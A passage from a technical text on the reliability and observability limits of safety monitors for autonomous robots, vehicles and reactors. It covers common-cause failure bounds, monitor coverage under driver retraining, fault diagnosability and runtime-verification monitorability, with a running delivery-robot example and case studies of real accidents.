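Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained how separately built components can fail together, and Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the explanation to components with different designs. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes how both models start from the fact that some situations are harder than others. If one component fails, the situation is probably hard, which makes the other component more likely to fail too.

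Write θ_A(x) for the probability that a component built by process A fails in situation x, and θ_B(x) for the same probability under process B. If two teams work separately, both components fail in situation x with probability θ_A(x) × θ_B(x). So separate work does produce independence within any one situation. But a robot meets a mixture of situations, and the average over that mixture is

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

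The covariance is positive if the situations that are hard for one component also tend to be hard for the other. If both components come from the same process, the covariance equals the variance of θ, which is zero only if every situation is equally hard.

Suppose 99% of the delivery robot's encounters with obstacles are easy, and the other 1% happen in thick fog, which weakens both the camera and the laser scanner.

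| Situation | Share of encounters | Each component fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 0.0001 | 0.00000001 |
| Hard | 1% | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| All | 100% | about 0.0011 | about 0.0001 |

If the two components failed independently, they would fail together with probability of about 0.0000012, the product of their overall failure rates. They fail together about 80 times as often as that, even though neither component influenced the other and the two teams never met. About 91% of the network's failures happen in fog, where the monitor fails one time in ten. The monitor's failure probability is therefore 0.09 when the network has failed, compared with 0.0011 overall.

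The monitor is still worth having in this example, because it reduces missed obstacles from 11 in 10,000 to one in 10,000. But an engineer who multiplied the two rates would greatly overstate its benefit.

The covariance can also be negative. Suppose the network's hard situations are people in beige coats against beige walls, the scanner's are glass doors, and each kind makes up 1% of encounters. The two components then fail together about twice in ten million encounters, a sixth as often as independence predicts. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, accept that this is possible in theory but know of no way to claim it with high confidence for a particular system. The possibility is still a reason to give the monitor a different kind of sensor, such as a radar that works in fog.

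### A monitor that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a special case in which engineers may multiply two small probabilities. The idea grew out of the difficulty of assessing protection at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, in the early 1990s. The station has two protection systems, and either can shut the reactor down. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software, partly because it also tests its own hardware and manages its spare parts. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code was free of faults, so the requirement was at most one failure in 1,000 demands (occasions when the reactor must shut down). The secondary system is hard-wired and does much less, and it was simple enough that engineers might have claimed it had no design faults.

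Channel A is the complex channel and channel B is the simple one. B is "perfect" if it would never fail on any demand, however long it stayed in service. Nobody can be certain that B is perfect, so p_B is the probability that it is imperfect, while p_A is the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand. The argument treats both probabilities as known and leaves out hardware breakdowns, which engineers understand better than design faults.

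1. On any demand, A either fails or succeeds, and B is either perfect or imperfect. That makes four cases.
2. If A succeeds, the reactor shuts down. If B is perfect, the reactor shuts down too. Only one case remains in which the whole system can fail: A fails and B is imperfect.
3. Even an imperfect B would catch some of A's failures. Nobody knows how many, so Littlewood and Rushby assume that it catches none. The probability of system failure is then at most P(A fails and B is imperfect).
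4. This equals P(A fails | B is imperfect) × p_B.
5. Whether B contains a fault somewhere is a settled fact about its design, and it is the same on every demand. It says nothing about whether the present demand is one that defeats A. So P(A fails | B is imperfect) is simply p_A.

Therefore

P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B.

The fifth step depends on p_B being the probability that B has a fault somewhere, rather than the probability that B fails on a given demand. If B fails on a demand, that is evidence that the demand is hard, so A is more likely to fail on it too. Learning only that B has a fault gives no such evidence. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two urns, one holding all possible demands and the other holding all the programs that B's developers might have written. The demand and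 B's program are drawn from separate urns, and neither draw affects the other.

If p_A is 0.001 and p_B is 0.01, the system fails on at most one demand in 100,000. The assumption in the third step makes this bound pessimistic, perhaps very pessimistic, but calculating it requires no information about which demands are hard.

The product p_A × p_B leaves out mistakes made above the level of the individual channels, such as a misunderstanding of when the reactor has to shut down. Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for these, which gives C + p_A × p_B. They propose 0.00001 for C, the limit that British nuclear guidance recommends for claims about common-cause failure. This doubles the total in the example to two in 100,000. Better channels can't bring the total below C. If p_A and p_B both fell to 0.0001, their product would be one in 100 million, but the total would remain just above one in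 100,000.

The value of p_B has to come from evidence such as formal proof, analysis and testing. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 0.01 and 0.0001 credible for a thoroughly analysed channel, but they admit that nobody has experience assessing such a probability.

Whether a robot's monitor can be perfect depends on what it is required to do. If the delivery robot's monitor must never miss a hazard on the pavement, it is certainly imperfect, because its scanner cannot detect a staircase leading down. Then p_B is 1, and the bound gives the company no credit for having a monitor. If the monitor only has to brake when the wheels turn too fast, a short program that compares one number with a limit might well be perfect. Littlewood and Rushby add that how well a monitored property matches the real danger varies from one demand to the next, so engineers have to measure that match as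 reliability and cannot claim it is perfect. Their result strongly supports simple monitors of simple quantities, but gives much less support to monitors that must detect pedestrians.

### Unwanted interventions

A second channel that can shut down a reactor can also shut it down for no reason. Littlewood and Rushby therefore extend the analysis to unwanted activations, and then to systems in which one channel does all the work and a simple monitor can only raise an alarm. For these, they bound the risk per unit of time by

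c₁ × (M₁ + F_A × P₁) + c₂ × (M₂ + F_B × P₂).

The first half concerns missed failures. c₁ is the loss from missing one, F_A is the rate at which the working channel fails dangerously, and P₁ is the probability that the monitor is imperfect at catching such failures. The second half concerns unwanted alarms. c₂ is the loss from one, P₂ is the probability that the monitor can raise them, and F_B is the rate at which it raises them if it can. M₁ and M₂ cover parts that the two channels share, such as sensors.

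The monitor must meet very different requirements in the two halves. In the first, F_A is already small because the working channel seldom fails, so a P₁ of 0.001 reduces the risk a great deal. In the second, the risk comes from the monitor alone. If an unwanted alarm is dangerous, P₂ may have to be as low as one in a million, unless tests can show that F_B is small too. The delivery robot's company can accept a larger P₂, because an unnecessary stop on a pavement does little harm.

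In May 1997, a monitor's unwanted activation temporarily blanked the main instrument displays of an American Airlines Airbus A300 while the pilots were trying to recover from a series of stalls. The monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as implausible and as a sign that a data bus had failed, so it reset the bus. The roll rates were real, but the monitor had followed its specification, so a proof that its program met that specification would not have revealed the problem.

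### How sure the assessors are

In practice nobody knows p_A and p_B. An assessor has only beliefs about them, and these may depend on each other even though the underlying events do not. For example, if channel A fails in testing, the assessor may suspect that its developers misunderstood the requirements, and would then doubt channel B as well.

Littlewood and Povyakalo avoid this problem with a rule they summarise as multiplying the claims and adding the doubts. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that p_A is below 0.00001 and 95% confident that p_B is below 0.01. The product of p_A and p_B can exceed one in ten million only if at least one of these claims is wrong. Each has a 5% probability of being wrong, so the probability that at least one is wrong is at most 10%, however the two doubts are related. The assessor can therefore be at least 90% confident that the system fails less than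 once in ten million demands.

That result leaves open what happens in the remaining 10%. If the assessor wants a single probability of failure instead of a confidence level, the worst case consistent with the same beliefs is a system that is certain to fail whenever both claims are wrong. The bound then rises to about 0.05, which is too high to be useful. If the assessor is also certain that p_A cannot exceed 0.001 and p_B cannot exceed 0.1, the bound falls to no more than one in 100,000. The bound therefore depends more on these worst-case limits than on the original claims.

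Testing turns out to be a poor way to become confident of perfection. A long run without failures may mean that a program is perfect, or that it fails extremely rarely. Zhao and colleagues report that, with only limited prior beliefs to go on, even an infinite run of successful tests need not raise an assessor's confidence in perfection. They therefore replace it with "quasi-perfection", a failure probability below some small number ε. If a reactor makes two demands a year for 50 years, an ε of 0.0001 gives a 99% chance that the channel never fails in its life. The bound becomes

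P(system fails) ≤ ε × (1 − p_B) + p_A × p_B,

where p_B is now the probability that B is not quasi-perfect. Successful tests do reduce this probability, but slowly. In one illustrative calculation, with ε at one in a million and an assessor who is optimistic from the start, the bound on p_B falls from 0.10 to 0.047 after 1,000 tests and to 0.025 after 100,000. Only after ten million does it approach one in a million.

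### A driver that learns and a monitor that does not

All of this work assumes that the two channels do not change, but a company may retrain a neural network every week. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, asked what happens to an unchanged monitor when the driver it monitors improves.

The driver was a neural network trained in the CARLA simulator by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards good driving, and saved at five stages of training. The monitor was well separated from the driver by the usual criteria. It contained no machine learning and used a laser scanner that the driver did not use. It tracked objects ahead over two successive scans and triggered emergency braking if the car was too close to an object to stop in time.

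The 2,400 test scenarios combined 150 starting points, four traffic levels and four random seeds. The easiest traffic level had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles in the town. The others doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles, or both. Each of the five drivers first drove every scenario without a monitor until it crashed or arrived. Terrosi and colleagues then replayed the same drive with the monitor switched on, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before the crash. They counted earlier alerts as false alarms and did not act on them, because slowing the car early might have prevented the crash by accident. Coverage was the share of the driver's crashes that the monitor prevented.

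At the easiest level, the driver alone crashed 0.95, 0.50, 0.66, 0.54 and 0.29 times per kilometre at the five successive training stages. Training reduced crashes overall, though not at every stage. The monitor's coverage at the same stages was 0.76, 0.76, 0.69, 0.72 and 0.57. The table compares the drivers from stages 2 and 5, which crashed least.

| Traffic | Crashes per km, driver alone | Coverage | Crashes per km, with monitor |
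|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest level | 0.50 → 0.29 | 0.76 → 0.57 | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 0.73 → 0.54 | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 0.75 → 0.60 | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 0.74 → 0.60 | 0.192 → 0.220 |

At all four levels, the driver improved but the car with its monitor became more dangerous. Averaged over the levels, crashes with the monitor rose from 0.154 to 0.174 per kilometre. An engineer who assumed that the coverage measured at stage 2 still held at stage 5 would have predicted 0.107, which is 39% too low.

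Lower coverage alone does not make a car less safe. Suppose a driver creates 100 hazards over some distance: 60 with a lorry in plain view, of which the monitor averts 90%, and 40 with someone stepping out from between parked cars, of which it averts half. That leaves 26 crashes, so coverage is 74%. If training removes 50 of the lorry hazards and changes nothing else, coverage falls to 58%, but crashes also fall, to 21. Crashes can rise only if the driver creates more hazards that the monitor handles badly. With 10 lorry hazards and 54 of the other kind, there are 28 crashes, although the driver creates 36 fewer hazards than before training. Something like this must have happened between stages 2 and 5, unless the monitor became worse at particular kinds of hazard, for example because the driver approached them faster.

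Terrosi and colleagues present their results as proof that the effect can occur, not as an estimate of how common it is. Their simulated car was unrealistically unsafe even at the end of training, which gave them plenty of crashes to count. The monitor could prevent crashes but never cause one, because the set-up excluded the effects of its false alarms. These were not rare, occurring in 0.4% to 1% of the moments when no crash was near. The study did not weigh crashes by severity. It also followed only one course of training and gives no margins of error, so the small rise at the easiest level might be chance. The drop in coverage is much harder to dismiss because it is large and appears at all four levels. Terrosi and colleagues propose repeating the training many times with more mature drivers and testing whether using the monitor's alerts as a training signal makes matters worse.

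The monitor made every version of the driver safer. But the study's results qualify one of the main arguments for separation, that a company can retrain its network without touching the monitor. Retraining leaves the proof that the monitor's program is correct intact, but it invalidates the coverage figure, which depends on the network as well as the monitor.

### Failures in service

The simplest way to lose independence is to use the same design twice. The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, Flight 501, in June 1996. It carried two identical units that worked out its position and attitude, so that one could take over if the other broke down. Both ran software reused from the slower Ariane 4. When a value related to the rocket's sideways speed grew too large for the space the program reserved for it, the backup unit shut down, and the active unit did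 the same a fraction of a second later. Like Elektra's triplicated computers, the spare could help only with breakdowns. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026), citing a review by Liu and Ma, names software faults present in every identical copy as the dominant common-cause concern in digital nuclear controls.

Separately designed systems can still depend on a shared component. In October 2008, an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, in Western Australia, twice pitched sharply nose-down, injuring more than 100 people. Littlewood and Rushby attribute this to a poor algorithm for removing false spikes from readings of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Airbus builds much of its flight control system in separately designed versions, but this algorithm had no separately designed backup.

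In February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost two engines for lack of fuel, although there was plenty in its other tanks. Two computers controlled the pumping of fuel between tanks, with the one rated healthier in charge. A fault prevented that computer from sending its commands. A separate device monitored the fuel levels and generated a warning, but the aircraft's warning computer was designed to ignore it unless both fuel computers had failed, and they were not classed as failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers added this condition to avoid false alarms, since the fuel computers had better data. The monitor therefore detected the danger independently, but a rule that depended on the health of the supervised system blocked its warning. The checklist of shared resources would have revealed this dependence only if someone had traced the warning all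 the way to the cockpit.

There is also encouraging experience from the Airbus fleets, whose flight control systems use diverse software and have flown for an enormous number of hours, apparently without a critical failure where diversity was in place. Zhao and colleagues point out that diversity may have caught the faults, or the software may have been so carefully made that there were hardly any to catch, and we can't tell which from the flight record.

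### What would settle the question for one system

The key quantity is P(M | S), the probability that the monitor fails given that the supervised system has failed. To estimate it, engineers have to run both components on the same situations and check each one's output against the correct answer. Knight and Leveson had a reference program that supplied the correct answers. A robot company needs people to label recordings, or some other source that depends on neither component, because an obstacle that both the network and the monitor miss appears in neither log.

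A small sample would be enough to detect strong dependence. In the fog example, suppose the company collects 100 obstacles that the network missed and replays them through the monitor. On average, the monitor would miss 0.1 of them if the two systems failed independently, but nine if fog made obstacles harder for both to detect.

Demonstrating independence takes far longer. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses no more than 0.11% of the obstacles that the network misses, the company would need about 2,700 network misses, all caught by the monitor. At the network's failure rate, that means roughly 2.5 million encounters. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli, concludes that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability life-critical software needs, and that the subjective arguments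 for independence are too weak to make it an axiom. Simulation can produce failures faster, but the estimate is then only as good as the simulator's models of fog, glass and beige coats, and the proportions in which they appear.

The company can avoid the problem for hazards that a very simple monitor can cover, such as excessive speed, by arguing that the monitor may be perfect, making a cautious estimate for common causes, and using the product p_A × p_B. It can't do this for pedestrians, so it has to test the network and the monitor together. Given Terrosi and colleagues' results, it has to repeat these tests whenever it retrains the network.

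## What a monitor cannot detect from what it observes

A safety monitor can have perfect hardware, a correct program and no fault in common with the supervised system, and still miss a hazard. It relies only on its readings, which are sometimes the same in a safe situation as in an unsafe one.

Suppose someone has collapsed in a doorway with one arm stretched across the pavement. The arm is about 10 centimetres thick, and the delivery robot's scanner sweeps 20 centimetres above the ground, so the beam passes over it. From five metres away to the moment of contact, the readings are the same as they would be if the arm were not there, so neither more readings nor better software would help the robot detect it.

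### Two rules for ambiguous readings

A history h is everything that has happened around the robot so far, and O(h) is the set of readings it produces. The monitor's decision depends only on O(h). If O(h₁) = O(h₂), the monitor makes the same decision for both histories, even if h₁ is safe and h₂ is not.

For a given record of readings o, let K(o) be the set of all histories that could have produced it. When K(o) contains both safe and unsafe histories, the designers can choose between two rules:

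- The cautious rule intervenes if at least one history in K(o) is unsafe. The monitor then misses nothing, but it raises a false alarm whenever the true history is one of the safe ones.
- The permissive rule intervenes only if every history in K(o) is unsafe. The monitor then never raises a false alarm, but it misses the hazard whenever the true history is one of the unsafe ones.

Neither rule works for the arm on the pavement. Every clear reading is consistent with an arm below the beam, so the robot never moves under the cautious rule and drives over the arm under the permissive one. Braking at random doesn't help either. If the monitor brakes with probability q on a clear reading, it misses the arm with probability 1 − q when one is there and stops needlessly with probability q when none is, so the two error rates always add up to 1.

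Gleirscher (2019), in *Risk Structures*, points out that when designers divide situations into safe and dangerous ones, they often leave many unlabelled. They can treat these as safe until they identify a danger, or as unsafe until they have shown otherwise. Gleirscher uses the first approach because the second can start by treating everything as unsafe. The harm from a false alarm also varies. In his example, an airbag that inflates for no reason may distract a human driver, who then loses control, while passengers in a self-driving car suffer only the shock of the bag.

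Most readings are noisy, so two situations seldom produce exactly the same record. Törngren and colleagues note that discretisation, quantisation and measurement error all limit what a monitor can observe. For noisy readings, the limit becomes

P(false alarm) + P(miss) ≥ Σₒ min{P(o | safe), P(o | unsafe)},

where the sum runs over all possible records. It equals 1 if the safe and unsafe situations produce every record equally often, and 0 if they have no record in common.

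Suppose a walking stick lies on the ground with its handle just reaching the scanner's beam. It causes a reflection in 30% of scans, while dust causes one in 5% of scans of an empty pavement. A monitor that brakes for any reflection in a single scan has a false-alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 70%. If it instead brakes when at least two of ten scans contain a reflection, and the scans are independent, the false-alarm rate is about 9% and the miss rate 15%. Repeated scans therefore help when the readings differ slightly between the two situations, but even a thousand scans would not help with the arm. At ten scans a second, the robot also travels 1.5 metres while the monitor collects the ten scans.

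### Position and speed

Control engineers have an exact test for whether readings determine a system's state. Rudolf Kalman introduced it around 1960 for linear systems, whose next state is a fixed linear function of the present one. For a state x with n components, where xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ and the readings are yₖ = Cxₖ, engineers stack the matrices C, CA, CA², …, CAⁿ⁻¹ into one matrix. The readings determine the state if and only if this matrix has rank n, meaning that its rows give n independent equations for the n unknowns.

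A robot moving along a street at constant speed has a state made up of its position p and speed v. After a time Δ, its position is p + vΔ and its speed is still v.

With a position sensor, the first reading is p and the second, taken Δ seconds later, is p + vΔ. These two different equations let the monitor solve for both the position p and the speed v. If the robot is at 4.0 metres and then, 0.2 seconds later, at 4.3 metres, its speed is 1.5 metres per second.

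A monitor with only a speed sensor cannot determine a robot's position p, however long it waits, because every reading gives the same speed v. Two robots ten metres apart on the same street, moving at the same speed, always produce identical readings.

The delivery robot's monitor has a wheel sensor and a scanner but no satellite receiver, so it cannot enforce a rule that keeps the robot out of a particular street. It can calculate the distance travelled from the wheel's turns, but not the starting point. Even if a technician enters the starting point by hand, a 1% error in the wheel's circumference puts the calculated position off by ten metres after a kilometre.

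Kalman's test gives a yes or no result and doesn't measure accuracy. If each position reading can be wrong by 3 centimetres, the speed estimate in the example can be wrong by 0.3 metres per second, even though the system passes the test. The test is also stricter than a safety monitor needs, because the monitor only has to tell safe states from unsafe ones. For a speed limit, it can do this without the robot's position. The test covers only the variables that engineers include in the state, and these usually don't include a pedestrian's intention to step off the kerb.

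### Faults that never show

Many hazards begin with a hidden fault, such as a stuck valve. Engineers who study these faults often model a machine as a discrete-event system, which jumps from one state to another when an event occurs. The monitor observes some events, such as commands and changes in sensor readings, but not others, including the faults.

Sampath, Lafortune and Teneketzis (1998), in *Active Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems*, build on a definition from their work of 1995. A fault is diagnosable if the monitor can always be certain of it within a bounded number of events after it occurs. More exactly, let P(w) be what remains of a history w after erasing the events that the monitor doesn't receive. There must be a number n such that, for every history s that ends with the fault and every continuation t of at least n events,

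every history w with P(w) = P(st) also contains a fault of that type.

In one example, a pump is connected to a valve, and the only sensor detects whether liquid is flowing. The valve can stick in its current position, open or closed. A controller must start the pump and open the valve when there is demand, and stop the pump and close the valve when there is none. It can do the two steps in either order.

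1. In one order, the controller starts the pump, opens the valve, closes the valve and stops the pump. When it closes the valve, the pump is still running, so the flow should stop. If it continues, the valve has stuck open.
2. In another order, the controller opens the valve, starts the pump, stops the pump and closes the valve. The flow stops with the pump, whether or not the valve then closes. In the next round, the valve is supposed to be open before the pump starts, so the flow again looks normal. The monitor never detects that the valve has stuck open.

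Both controllers do the job equally well and use the same sensor. Whether the fault can be found depends only on the order of the commands.

Sampath and colleagues give an exact test for whether a fault can always be detected. Engineers build a "diagnoser", a machine that tracks every state the system could be in and marks those reached through a fault. The diagnoser's own state is called uncertain when it includes both marked and unmarked system states. The fault fails the test if the diagnoser can loop through uncertain states forever while the real system could be following a matching loop either with or without the fault. The second order of commands allows such a loop.

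The delivery robot's brake could have the same problem. Suppose the robot normally slows down with its motors, and the monitor applies the brake only once the robot is standing still. Then a worn brake and a good one produce the same readings until the monitor has to use the brake to stop the moving robot in an emergency.

Diagnosability is a limited guarantee. The bound n is a number of events, not a length of time, and the system may do harm before n events have occurred. The definition also covers only faults that the engineers included in the model.

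### Requirements that no record can settle

A monitor cannot tell whether some requirements are met, even if it receives every signal without error. A typical one is "every request is eventually answered", written G(r → F a) in temporal logic. If a customer asked a robot for help an hour ago and is still waiting, the requirement is not yet violated, because the robot may still answer. If the robot has answered every request so far, the monitor still cannot confirm the requirement, because the robot may ignore the next request.

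In *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart give monitors three verdicts for such cases: "true" if every possible continuation of the record satisfies the requirement, "false" if none does, and "inconclusive" otherwise. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) proves that the verdict is always inconclusive when the requirement is that every request is eventually answered. Any finite record could be followed forever by requests alone, which would violate the requirement, or by answers alone, which would satisfy it.

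Amir Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks called a requirement monitorable after a given record if some continuation of that record leads to a verdict. Later writers disagree about when a requirement is monitorable in general. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) distinguishes the usual reading, in which a verdict must remain possible after every record, from a weaker one, in which it must be possible after at least one. The weaker reading seems closer to what Pnueli and Zaks intended.

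The readings differ for a requirement such as "the robot passes its self-test at start-up, and goes on passing it again and again for ever". If the robot fails at start-up, the monitor can report a violation at once. If it passes, the record is an "ugly prefix", meaning that no verdict is possible however long the monitor keeps observing. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) uses a formula of this form. According to *Time for Timed Monitorability* (2025), researchers proposed the weaker reading because such requirements can still be worth monitoring.

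More sensors would not help here, because the missing information is about the future. A deadline usually removes the problem. A flight rule for NASA's experimental SwiftUAS aircraft required it to reach 600 feet within 40 seconds of a take-off command. After 40 seconds, the record shows whether the aircraft complied. However, the deadline changes the requirement, since an aircraft that takes 41 seconds now breaks the rule, so somebody has to choose a time limit that matches the real danger.

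Most safety requirements don't have this difficulty. "The robot never touches a person" is monitorable, because any violation happens at a definite moment. But the harm happens at that same moment, so the monitor enforces the braking threshold of 1.05 metres instead. A requirement can be monitorable even if the scanner cannot detect the obstacle.

### How many faulty modules a monitor can identify

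A monitor can detect some faults in perception modules by comparing their outputs, as the Apollo monitors did. For instance, it can detect that a satellite position is wrong if the map shows the middle of a lake there. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) shows how many faulty modules can be identified from such disagreements.

They adapted a model that Preparata, Metze and Chien had devised for computers that test one another. Each module tests some of the others and returns "pass" or "fail". A healthy module always gives the right result, while a faulty one may give either. A system of n modules is t-diagnosable if the test results always identify the faulty modules, provided that there are no more than t of them. This is true exactly when three conditions hold:

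1. n is at least 2t + 1.
2. At least t other modules test each module.
3. For every p from 0 to t − 1, any group of n − 2t + p modules tests more than p modules outside the group.

The first condition prevents an even split between working and faulty modules. In such a split, each half may pass its own members and fail the other half, and the results don't show which half is faulty. The second condition prevents a module's few testers from hiding its fault. If they are all faulty, they can return the same results whether or not the module works.

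Consider five modules in a ring, where module 1 tests 2, 2 tests 3, and so on until 5 tests 1. Suppose module 5 fails module 1, module 2 fails module 3, and the other three tests pass. Modules 1 and 3 may be faulty, or modules 1 and 2 may be faulty, with module 2 wrongly failing a healthy module 3. Both explanations fit the results, so this ring cannot always identify two faulty modules, though it can always identify one.

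Larger systems may not be able to identify more faulty modules. Antonante and colleagues analysed a car's localisation system with 11 modules that combined satellite positioning, a laser scanner, a map, cameras and motion sensors. Having 11 modules allowed t = 5 under the first condition. But one module had only two testers, which limited t to 2, and a group of eight modules tested only one module outside it, which reduced t to 1. The designers could therefore count on identifying only one faulty module out of 11.

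A monitor can identify more faults if it also compares outputs over time. A car can't jump ten metres between two readings, so each module's output at one moment can be used to check its output at the next. Antonante and colleagues tested this on the modules that publish 100 times a second, using three successive moments. Adding the checks across moments raised the number of faults the monitor could identify from one at a single moment to three within 0.02 seconds. The gain is smaller than it appears, because a module that stays faulty at all three moments counts as three faults.

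When the camera and laser scanner software in Apollo both missed the deer, the two modules passed each other's tests. A system that can identify one faulty module is not guaranteed to catch two that fail together. Detecting that something is wrong, without identifying the faulty module, requires only that a healthy module test a faulty one. In later work, Antonante and colleagues also derive probabilistic bounds on the average number of mistakes a monitor makes, which are more useful when nobody knows in advance how many modules might fail.

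### What different checks require

How much a monitor has to observe depends on the kind of requirement it checks. *A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems* (Schirmer, Torens and colleagues, 2023) sorts the requirements for autonomous aircraft into five levels. The table gives one of the paper's examples for each level and adds the signals a monitor would need to check it.

| Level | Example | Signals the monitor needs |
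|---|---|---|
| Item | The laser scanner produces a value every second | The scanner's output |
| System | Acceleration added up over a second matches the change in velocity | Two different measurements |
| Aircraft | After a command to climb, the altimeter shows a climb within a second | The controller's commands and the altimeter |
| Mission | The aircraft reaches waypoint A, then B, then G | Its position and the flight plan |
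| Operation | The aircraft starts a safe landing within 30 seconds after an emergency helicopter enters the airspace | Reports of other traffic |

The delivery robot's separate monitor can check that its own scanner works and compare the wheel speed with how fast the distance to a wall shrinks. It cannot check whether the robot is on its planned route. It also cannot check whether the robot obeys the neural network's commands, because it doesn't receive them.

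Schirmer and colleagues conclude that a monitor should ideally have access to everything on board. This conclusion fits the middle levels of their hierarchy better than the top one. To check an operation-level rule such as a geofence, which keeps the aircraft inside a permitted area, a monitor needs only the aircraft's position and a map. It can have its own copy of both and so stay separate from the system it monitors.

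The top level also offers a way to handle some faults that the monitor can't observe. Schirmer and colleagues describe a drone that takes photographs and falls out of the sky about once every thousand hours. The drone is unsafe, but its flights may be safe if they take place only over land where nobody lives. The monitor then has to observe the drone's location instead of predicting the failure.

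A monitor that receives all the signals may still lack the memory for some checks. It can keep a running average with little storage, but to find the median over a period it must store every value received in that period. If a mission can gain any number of new waypoints and the monitor times each one separately, engineers can't know in advance the most memory it will need. They can still run such checks afterwards on the flight log.

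### Two accidents

On 7 July 2016, a Knightscope patrol robot failed to detect a fallen toddler, and accounts of the accident differ. Masson, citing the company, writes that the boy's injury was minor. Knightscope said that the robot swerved to avoid the boy, who then fell in front of it, and that neither its vibration sensor nor its motors registered contact. The boy's mother said that the robot knocked him down and kept going.

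On either account, the robot's sensors did not show whether something low lay directly in front of it. They could detect a standing child but not a fallen one, so they stopped detecting the child when the danger was greatest. The company's remark about the vibration sensor and the motors suggests a second gap. If their readings are the same when the robot rolls against a small child as when it rolls over the floor, it cannot even stop after contact.

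On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then moved off to get out of the traffic and dragged her about six metres, at up to 11 kilometres an hour. Cruise told the American road-safety regulator in its recall report that the software had classified the impact as a collision from the side, after which the taxi was meant to pull over.

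Here the missing observation was whether anyone was under the car. Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the technical causes, reported that the pedestrian's feet and lower legs stayed in view of a side camera until the taxi's final stop, but the software didn't keep track of them. The software's summary, "side impact", therefore omitted the evidence in the camera image that distinguished this collision from a harmless bump. A monitor that received only the summary could not have recovered that evidence.

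Cruise said that with its updated software, the taxi would have stayed where it was. This follows the cautious rule of assuming, after certain collisions, that someone may be under the car. The rule makes sense because failing to detect a person can kill them, while a false alarm leaves a taxi blocking a lane. However, stopping is unsafe in some places.

### More sensors, active tests and wider margins

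The most direct remedy is to add a sensor. Suppose the designers give the delivery robot's monitor a second scanner, also 20 centimetres above the ground but tilted so that its beam meets a level pavement two metres ahead. On an empty pavement, it reads about two metres. An arm 10 centimetres thick crosses the beam once it is less than two metres away, and the reading shrinks. At the top of a staircase, the beam passes over the edge and the reading suddenly grows or disappears. In both cases, this leaves 0.95 metres before the robot must brake.

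But a single reading from the new sensor can't distinguish an arm from a slope. If the pavement rises by 5%, the beam meets it sooner, and at the foot of the slope the scanner reads 1.33 metres, the same as for an arm at that distance. Successive readings can resolve the ambiguity, because as the robot moves forward 30 centimetres, the distance to an arm shrinks by 30 centimetres, while the distance to the slope shrinks by only 10.

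This scanner belongs to the monitor, so it barely reduces the monitor's independence, but the two systems still share the chassis. If the network brakes hard and the robot tips forward by one degree, the beam meets the ground at 1.7 metres, and the monitor may register the pavement as an obstacle. The robot's own camera would reveal more than a second scanner, but using it would make the monitor less independent, as described earlier.

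An active test makes the system do something that reveals a hidden fault. For example, Sampath and colleagues' pump controller may use the order of commands that hides a stuck valve, as long as it next uses the order that would reveal the fault, starting the pump before opening the valve. The delivery robot could apply its brake every morning while rolling slowly across the depot. The wheel sensor would then show whether the brake still slows the robot as much as the monitor's calculation assumes.

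A morning brake test requires no new sensor, but the supervised network has to take part. It must start the robot rolling at the right speed, and someone must add the test to its schedule. If a network fault prevents the test, the monitor gets no evidence about the brake. Designers can have the monitor keep the brake on until the robot has passed. A network fault can then delay deliveries, but it can't make a worn brake look sound. The test also shows the brake's condition only at the time of the test, so if the brake wears out at noon, the monitor won't detect it until the next morning.

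A wider margin helps when the scanner's readings are slightly wrong. If they can be off by 5 centimetres, the designers can raise the braking threshold from 1.05 to 1.10 metres. This makes the monitor less permissive but leaves it just as independent. A higher threshold doesn't protect the arm under the horizontal beam, because the scanner can't detect the arm at any distance. The only margin that helps there is a lower speed. At 0.5 metres per second, the robot hits the arm with a ninth of the energy it would have at 1.5.

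### Showing that the observations suffice

A single counterexample can prove a set of sensors inadequate. An engineer can lay a dummy arm on the pavement, record the scanner's readings, then remove the arm and record them again. If the readings match, no rule that uses this scanner alone can protect people lying on the ground, so improving the software won't help.

Proving that the sensors are adequate is harder, because it means ruling out every such pair. For discrete-event models, a computer can do this before anyone builds the machine. *Diagnosability of Discrete-Event Systems with Uncertain Observations* describes a method from 2001 called the twin plant, which runs in time polynomial in the size of the model. It joins two copies of the model, one with the fault and one without, and allows only moves that produce the same observations in both. If the copies can continue this way for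 ever, the observations are insufficient; otherwise, the monitor will eventually detect the fault.

For a safety monitor, engineers would have to tighten this check by requiring the two copies to diverge before the last moment at which an intervention still works. For the delivery robot at full speed, that moment comes when an obstacle is 1.05 metres away. The size of the model is also a problem in practice. A machine with 20 parts, each either working or broken, has about a million states, and checking the twin plant may require examining a trillion pairs of states.

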